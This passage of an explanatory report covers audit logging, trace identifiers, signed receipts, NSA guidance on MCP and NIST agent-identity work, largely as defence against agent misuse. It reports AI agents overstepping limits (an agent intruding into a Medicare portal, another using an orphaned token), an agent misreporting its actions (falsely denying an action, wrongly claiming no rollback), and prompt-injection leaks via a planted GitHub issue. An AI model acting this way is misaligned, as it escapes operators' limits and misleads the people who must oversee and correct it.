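One of its ten practices is for these organizations to collect, retain and analyze evidence. Three others are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The organizations should also set criteria for recognizing incidents, rehearse reporting them, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. A rehearsal might have led OpenAI to find a better contact than a public inbox. All ten practices are voluntary, so they don't oblige a company to notify anyone.

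The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or security measures. Actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker directed them. By this definition, the Medicare intrusion looks like a control incident, but the leak through a planted GitHub issue does not. The affected website may receive similar requests in both cases, so to tell them apart, an investigator needs the operator's records of what the agent had read before it acted.

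### What each side's records could show

An operator such as OpenAI can record an agent's task, the text the model produced, every command it sent and every response it received. These records can show why the agent visited a website and what it did there, but not everything that happened on the server. For example, OpenAI can't tell from its records whether someone else had found the same vulnerability before the government fixed it.

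A website's log typically contains the time of each request, the network address it came from, the page requested and the size of the response. A request may also include the name of the program that sent it, but the sender chooses that name. The address may belong to a data center with thousands of customers. The Medicare portal serves anonymous visitors, so there was no account to look up. Its log might have shown unusual requests, but not that an agent had made them.

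Investigators therefore need both records. They could use the portal's log to test OpenAI's account, for example by checking whether the server sent more data than the agent's record contains. The agency could use OpenAI's record to identify which of the portal's many requests to examine. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence" in its first email, but the agency took twelve days to ask for details.

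The public can't make this comparison because neither the agent's full record nor the portal's log appears to be public. The documents tabled in parliament are correspondence, so outsiders have only each side's account of what its records show.

The same limit applies to reassurances from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but the public depends entirely on Anthropic's own search. The inquiry has recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and those experts could check such claims if they were allowed to read the transcripts.

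### Why an agent's own account is not enough

An agent can give a wrong answer when asked what it did. If the earlier steps are no longer in the model's context, it can only guess at them. Even if they are still there, it can misdescribe them, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't roll back his database. An attacker could also plant text that shapes the answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action.

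An agent's answer can still help an investigator decide where to look, but the evidence should come from an audit log. That log should be on a machine the agent doesn't control, because an agent that can delete a database can probably delete a log too.

### A useful record of Dana's refund

In July, ASD (2026) was already advising organizations to log their agents' actions and outcomes. The NSA more specifically asks them to log every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An auditor can later use the hash to check that a long result is unchanged, without needing a second copy.

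For the $40 refund on the cracked kettle, the shop's tool server could store this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T15:04:09Z",
  "trace_id": "7d3f0a92c5e84b16a0f1d2b3c4e59687",
  "principal": "dana",
  "agent": "support-assistant",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1182", "amount_usd": 40 },
  "approval": {
    "question": "Refund $40.00 for one kettle (order A-1182) to the customer's card?",
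    "answer": "accept"
  },
  "result": "Refunded $40.00 on order A-1182."
}
```

An auditor can trust some of these fields more than others. The principal, the person on whose authority the agent acts, comes from the token that the server validated, and the server observed the arguments and the result itself. The agent's name is less reliable because the client supplies it. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, clients should identify themselves this way on each request. The approval is also less reliable because it arrives through the client.

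The exact arguments matter because a summary can hide the error. "Dana's agent issued a refund" would be true whether the refund was $40 or $400. The time zone matters too. Albanese dated the Medicare intrusion to June 18, while the tabled documents put it in the early hours of June 19 in eastern Australia. Both dates are right, because it was still June 18 in California and in UTC, the standard time marked by the "Z" in the record. An investigator who compared two logs without knowing their time zones could search the wrong day.

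The server should also log the calls it refuses. The NSA wants logs to help detect authorization failures and repeated or malformed requests, which may be the first sign that an agent is trying things it shouldn't.

### Linking the records of several systems

Dana's refund is recorded in at least three places. The host has the conversation, the tool server has the record above, and the payment company has the payment. The payment company sees only the shop's key, so its log doesn't mention Dana. If the shop issued six refunds of $40 that afternoon, an auditor might struggle to match them.

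A trace identifier solves this. Software at the start of the task generates a random number, and every system that handles the task stores it and passes it on. Many companies already do this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how requests move through software. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol documents where to put the identifier in a tool call:

```json
"_meta": {
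  "traceparent": "00-7d3f0a92c5e84b16a0f1d2b3c4e59687-51c8e2a97b046d3f-01"
}
```

The long number is the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task. The shorter number after it identifies the step that made this call, so an auditor can work out which call led to which. The conventions also cover two optional fields. `tracestate` holds data that particular monitoring products need, and `baggage` holds other details that should travel with the request.

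In its May guidance, the NSA asks for logs that trace a sequence of actions across sessions. MCP has since removed sessions, which makes a shared identifier more important. But a faulty or malicious client can send a false identifier or reuse an old one, so a server must never treat it as proof of who is calling.

It also stops at the first system that doesn't pass it on. The agent at PocketOS called Railway's API directly, and the agent in Australia was visiting an ordinary website. An operator can partly close this gap by sending all of an agent's network traffic through a gateway that records it, as the October practices recommend for agents that need network access. The website may ignore any identifier the gateway adds, but the operator still has a complete list of outgoing requests that doesn't depend on the agent.

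The same revision deprecated MCP's own logging feature, which let a server send diagnostic messages to the client, such as a warning that a database was slow to respond. Under the new revision, a server may send these messages only when the client's request asks for them. The feature was never an audit log, and an auditor checking a client couldn't rely on messages that the client had chosen to receive and could throw away.

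The feature still works for now, but the maintainers tell developers not to add it to new software. They suggest OpenTelemetry instead or, for local servers, `stderr`, where programs normally print error messages. OpenTelemetry is better for audits if it sends the records to storage that neither the agent nor the tool server can edit. Messages sent to `stderr` go to the program that started the server, which may not keep them.

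### What a signed receipt proves

Whoever runs an ordinary log can change it, and trace identifiers don't fix that. MCP relies on encrypted connections, which protect messages in transit but leave nothing an outsider can check months later. The NSA suggests digitally signing the messages themselves and adding expiry times and replay protection.

A signed receipt applies this to the result of a tool call. After the refund, the shop's server would sign a record of the arguments, the result, the time and the trace identifier, then return it to Dana's client. If the shop later claimed it had refunded only $4, Dana's copy would contradict that claim. AP2 already uses such receipts for purchases.

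Like a signature on a tool description, the receipt's signature identifies the signing key and shows that the text hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. A faulty server can sign "Refunded $40.00" when the payment failed, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. The receipt also doesn't show that Dana wanted the refund, which is why AP2 uses separate mandates to record the buyer's approval.

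A server could also hide a call by not issuing a receipt for it. If each receipt included a hash of the previous one, that would expose a gap in the middle of the series, but the server could still drop the latest few unless somebody else held copies.

The NSA gives no figures for the overhead of signing. A signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, takes up 64 bytes, and an ordinary processor can produce one in well under a millisecond. Managing the keys is harder. Each server needs a key that the agent can't reach, and an auditor must be able to find out years later which key was valid on a given day.

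Receipts for tool calls would have done little in the Australian case, because the agent didn't go through a cooperating tool server, but a related method could have helped. In June, OpenAI could have computed a hash of each day's agent records and deposited it with an independent body, which would have signed and dated it. When OpenAI showed investigators the full record of the intrusion in September, they could then have confirmed that nobody had edited it since June, though not that the original record was complete. The independent body would have learned nothing about OpenAI's research, because it would have held only the hashes.

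### How much to keep, and for how long

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. Dana's refund record contains little more than an order number, but the arguments of another call might include a customer's address or a patient's diagnosis. A log that copies these details is a second database of sensitive information, often with weaker protection than the original. It also lets an employer follow everything Dana does.

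Much of this is avoidable. The shop's log needs the order number, not the customer's name, and it never needs a password or access token. `baggage` shouldn't contain personal details, since other companies may receive it. With a trace identifier, the shop doesn't have to copy every conversation into its own log. The conversation can stay with the host, and an investigator with a good reason can use the identifier to find it.

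Hashing sensitive arguments protects less than people might expect. There are only 10,000 possible refunds from one cent to $100, so anyone with the hash of an amount can try them all. A hash that also depends on a secret key stops anyone without the key from doing this. But the auditor can still only confirm a guess, so for actions that move money or delete data, the shop should keep the exact arguments, encrypt them, and record who opens them.

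The hardest choice is when to delete records. OpenAI documented the Medicare intrusion up to 55 days after it happened, using records it still had from its June runs. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could not have found the intrusion in that review. The privacy case for early deletion is fairly weak for those records because they came from internal training and evaluation runs. It is much stronger for customers' conversations, where a company could delete the full text early but keep the short record of each tool call for longer.

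## What the NSA and NIST ask for

Two US agencies published voluntary advice on these problems in 2026. The NSA covered MCP in an information sheet in May, and NIST is working on how companies should identify agents and limit their authority.

### The NSA's diagnosis

The NSA writes that MCP's spread "has outpaced the development of its security model". It compares MCP to early web protocols, whose loose designs gave developers freedom but little guidance on using them safely. It also doubts that patching one interface at a time will help, because flaws often arise where two components make different assumptions.

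One such assumption is that a tool's name identifies it. Some software that coordinates MCP tools automatically looked up names in public registries or local modules, so an attacker could publish a tool under a trusted tool's name and the software would load the attacker's code. Another assumption is that one agent's output is safe for the next agent to act on.

The sheet is less reliable on individual incidents. It attributes the GitHub leak to a lack of granular permissions, which it says let "malicious or compromised tools" read private repositories. But the tools in Invariant Labs' demonstration were genuine, and GitHub offers tokens limited to chosen repositories.

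### What the NSA wants companies to do

Most of the NSA's requests apply ordinary security practice to MCP. The first is to divide tools and models into trust zones by the data they handle. Dana's shop could put a weather tool in one zone and customer records in another, then control which agents may reach each zone. A filtering proxy would limit outgoing connections to approved addresses.

The NSA prefers a local server for private data, which reduces the risk of leaks to outsiders. But a server that runs on an employee's own machine normally has all of that employee's permissions. The advice is therefore safe only if every tool is also sandboxed, as the NSA requests, with operating system features such as AppArmor on Linux or AppContainers on Windows.

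The NSA also wants servers to check parameters more thoroughly. In its example, a mathematics tool takes a `context` argument as well as a formula. An attacker could use `context` to make the tool read or write files, even though the formula and the answer look normal. A server should check the type, range and size of every argument, and whether the value makes sense where the tool will use it. For example, it should reject an `amount_usd` of 4,000 for a $40 kettle, even if 4,000 is within the allowed range.

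A tool's output needs checking too, because it becomes the next step's input. The NSA suggests limiting its length, scanning it for forbidden keywords and searching it for hidden instructions. This is probably the NSA's weakest request. A length limit is easy to apply and reliable, but an attacker can write an injection in ordinary words, and many ready-made detectors missed the one in the GitHub demonstration.

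The request for signed messages matters most when a call passes through other software on its way to the server, because encryption protects a message only between the two ends of a connection. If a gateway decrypts Dana's refund call and sends it on, a signature from her client would let the server detect any change the gateway made.

The remaining requests are mostly for routine maintenance. Companies should keep an inventory of their MCP servers, install security updates and scan their own networks for unapproved servers. Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers, for example, fixed a flaw that let attackers use crafted messages to run code through it. The NSA also warns that developers no longer maintain many popular MCP servers.

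### Which criticisms the July revision answered

The NSA's sheet cites the November 2025 specification, which the maintainers replaced two months after the sheet came out. The July 2026 revision dealt with only some of the criticisms:

| The NSA's criticism | Position since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| An attacker can hijack a session and pose as a legitimate client | Answered, because the protocol no longer has sessions |
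| The protocol doesn't tie a session to an identity | Moved to developers, who must tie each state handle to a verified user |
| Servers often don't keep different tasks and their data apart | Moved to developers, for the same reason |
| Authorization is optional | Stands |
| Clients and servers have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions | Stands |
| The protocol sets no binding rules for replacing and revoking tokens | Stands, although the specification recommends short lifetimes |
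| A server can change its tools after the user has approved them | Stands, unless the client pins the descriptions |
| The protocol doesn't make repeated calls safe | Stands, because a server's label is only a hint |
| The protocol can't verify that a message is unaltered | Stands |

The NSA objects more broadly that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients make requests and servers answer them. The revision also narrowed this problem. Since July, a server can send a user questions only in reply to a call.

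The maintainers could settle some of the remaining points, for example by requiring authorization on every remote server that can change data. No protocol can settle the others. Only the shop can tell whether a second refund request is a duplicate or a new, legitimate request. The NSA also warns that attackers can exhaust a server with complex but legitimate tasks, so each operator has to decide how much work to accept from one caller.

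### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked companies and researchers how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The questions included whether an agent's identity should last for one task or be permanent, how a company can apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions.

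One of the less obvious questions is whether an agent should combine records that its user may look up individually. Dana may look up any single order, but her agent could use that access to build a table of every customer's spending. A server that checks each lookup separately would allow every lookup the agent needs.

The paper outlines a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The candidate standards include MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The first phase would cover only agents inside companies, not external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't have covered how Services Australia could recognize OpenAI's agent.

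The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project is still early, and NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists a draft project description as a future step.

NIST gives more direct advice in its August blog post. Most importantly, it asks companies to stop letting agents use people's credentials and instead give each agent its own identifier, credential and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. The shop's log would then show that the support assistant acted for Dana, instead of listing only Dana. The shop could also shut off a faulty assistant without locking Dana out of her work.

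Giving an agent its own identity wouldn't be enough by itself. The agent at PocketOS used a token that its owner had made for another purpose, and it could have done the same even if it had had one. NIST warns that agents may find such "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain privileges, so it also asks for short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and for companies to clean up credentials in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

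The post also criticizes the common practice of running coding agents under the developer's own account. The agent then has the developer's access, and its actions are hard to distinguish from the developer's in the records. NIST accepts that people will keep working this way because it is convenient, and suggests running such agents in a tightly controlled container.

Consumer agents are a harder case because a shop has almost no control over the agent a customer brings. If the customer has given the agent a password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says the FIDO Alliance's work on credentials for agents is still early, and that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy to use.

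NIST followed this in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Industry groups have also written guidance, including the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards and has security vendors as members, told NIST in March that people and agents expect finer control than today's identity systems provide. The gap is widest when one agent passes work to another.

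### One user, two agents and a server

Suppose Dana's support agent passes the refund request for the cracked kettle to a returns agent instead of issuing the refund itself. The returns agent calls the shop's refund server, which must approve or reject a $40 refund on order A-1182.

In a simple setup, the support agent might give the returns agent Dana's token. The server can verify that the token is genuine, belongs to Dana and is meant for this server. But it can't detect that a different program is presenting the token, and the returns agent can do everything the token permits until it expires.

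The returns agent could use its own credential instead. The server can then identify the calling program, but has no proof that Dana is involved. The words "on behalf of Dana" in a request are only text that a model wrote. The returns agent probably has permission to refund any order, so somebody without refund rights could persuade it to issue them a refund, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

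OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published in 2020, offers a better way:

1. The support agent calls the returns agent with a token that names Dana as the user, the support agent as the program acting for her, and the returns agent as the audience.
2. The returns agent sends that token to the shop's login service, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for a token for the refund server.
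3. The login service checks whether the returns agent may act for Dana. If so, it issues a new token with only the permissions this job needs.
4. The returns agent calls the refund server with the new token.

The server would find something like this inside the token:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "refund-server",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "returns-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
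  },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1796137749
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names Dana. The outer `act` names the program making the call, and the inner one names the program that acted before it. The server can refuse the call if either Dana or the returns agent isn't allowed to make refunds, and it can record all three names.

The standard requires servers to base their decisions on the user and the current caller, and to treat earlier agents in the chain as information only. So if the shop wants to stop the support agent from starting refunds, the login service has to refuse the exchange. The standard also allows the login service to issue a token without an `act` field, in which case the token identifies only Dana to the server. It doesn't require the new token to have fewer permissions than the old one, so the shop has to set that rule itself.

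Other standards and drafts would fill some of these gaps. The table gives their status when NIST described them in August, except where it gives another date:

| Specification | What it could add to Dana's refund | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for one refund of up to $40, instead of all refunds | IETF standard since 2023 |
| Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) | Proof that the caller holds a particular key, so a copied token is useless without it | IETF standard since 2023 |
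| ID-JAG, the signed statement behind MCP's extension for companies | A way for the shop's identity provider to vouch for Dana to another company's service | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the user and the job that every program in the chain passes on | In development |
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) | Verifiable identities for programs that run on different systems | Emerging, with an active IETF working group in November |
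| AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) | A way to trace who delegated what to which agent | An exploratory IETF session in November |

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes the November meeting, where identifying agents was a recurring theme. She points out that the underlying problems are decades old. She also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. The token above, for example, identifies Dana to every server that receives it, even if the server only has to verify that the request comes from an authorized employee.

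DPoP would discourage the support agent from handing Dana's token to the returns agent. The server would check that the sender holds the support agent's key, which the returns agent shouldn't have, so the developers would have a reason to use token exchange.

Transaction Tokens would help most against changes to a request after it starts. The shop could issue a token at the start that fixes the order as A-1182 and the amount as $40. If planted text later made the returns agent request $400, the server could compare the two amounts and refuse. The design is meant for systems within one company, and it can't correct a mistake made before the token is issued, such as the support agent asking for $400 at the start.

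None of these specifications gives the server the reason for the agents' actions. A note planted in the order could mislead the support agent, which would then send a bad request down the chain with valid tokens. To detect this, the agents would also have to pass on labels for untrusted data, as in the fix by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

The chain is harder to verify if an outside company runs the returns agent. The shop's login service may have no record of that agent, and the shop must decide whether to trust the other company's statements about it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that delegation works differently across such a boundary and that one agent may act for several principals within a single task.

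WorkOS, which sells identity products, advises companies whose systems depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer". It also says that NIST calls such chains an open question, but in its concept paper NIST asks more generally how to handle authority that an agent uses "on behalf of" someone, and the August post mentions chains only in connection with Transaction Tokens. The advice is still sound, because the mechanisms for passing limits from one agent to the next are unfinished.

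### Checks in each server or in a gateway

A company can put these checks in each tool server or in a gateway in front of all of them. The refund server can look up the facts it needs, including the price of the kettle, whether the shop has already refunded it, and whether a batch of refunds belongs to Dana. A gateway receives only the tool's name, an order number and the figure 40, unless the shop also gives it access to the order database. A check inside the server also applies to every call, including any that bypasses the gateway.

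The drawback is that every developer has to write the checks correctly. A company might use 20 servers from a dozen suppliers, some of whom have stopped maintaining their code. Given the results of the Censys scan, the company would be unwise to assume that all 20 are safe.

A gateway gives the shop one place to require a login, keep a list of approved tools and cut off a faulty agent. It can protect an old server that doesn't check tokens, as long as that server accepts connections only from the gateway. It can also enforce rules that involve several servers, such as stopping an agent from sending email after the agent has read messages from strangers. To do this, the gateway must know which calls belong to the same task, and since July it can't use MCP sessions for that. A trace identifier would help with honest clients, but a malicious client could start a new one for each call.

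However, a gateway is a single point of failure. If it stops working, every agent that uses it loses its tools. Backup copies help with an outage but not with a bad rule, which applies to every server at once. A break-in would be worse. MCP doesn't let a gateway forward Dana's token to the servers behind it, so the gateway needs separate credentials for them. An attacker who controlled the gateway could use all of those credentials and read every call.

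The NSA says security proxies designed for MCP "remain limited and are still maturing" and advises caution with sensitive data.

Some activity never reaches an MCP gateway. A local server exchanges messages with its client on the user's machine. The agent at PocketOS called Railway's API without using MCP. When a server acts on a downstream system, only the earlier call to the server passes through the gateway. A gateway would have passed on an ordinary request to postmark-mcp without detecting the blind copy that the server added afterward.

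VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026) makes the fair point that trust has to be reassessed at every hand-off between agents. It says companies need to find the agents they already run, tie credentials to hardware, authorize individual actions and keep a continuous record. Cisco sponsored the article and sells identity products, so it has an interest in making central controls sound sufficient, but these needs are real. A central product can do much of the work of finding agents and keeping records, but authorizing a particular refund still takes information that the refund server has.

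NIST's August post mentions AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that allows a compromise. It gives servers a standard way to request a decision from a separate policy service. The refund server would send the user, the action and the facts about the order. The policy service would apply the shop's rules and reply, and the server would enforce the decision. The shop could then change its refund limit in one place, without having to program a gateway to interpret kettle orders.

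The policy service can fail too, so each server needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer. The refund server should refuse refunds, since a customer can wait an hour for $40. The shop might let staff keep looking up orders under the last rules the server received, but then an employee who lost access that morning could still read orders until the service came back.
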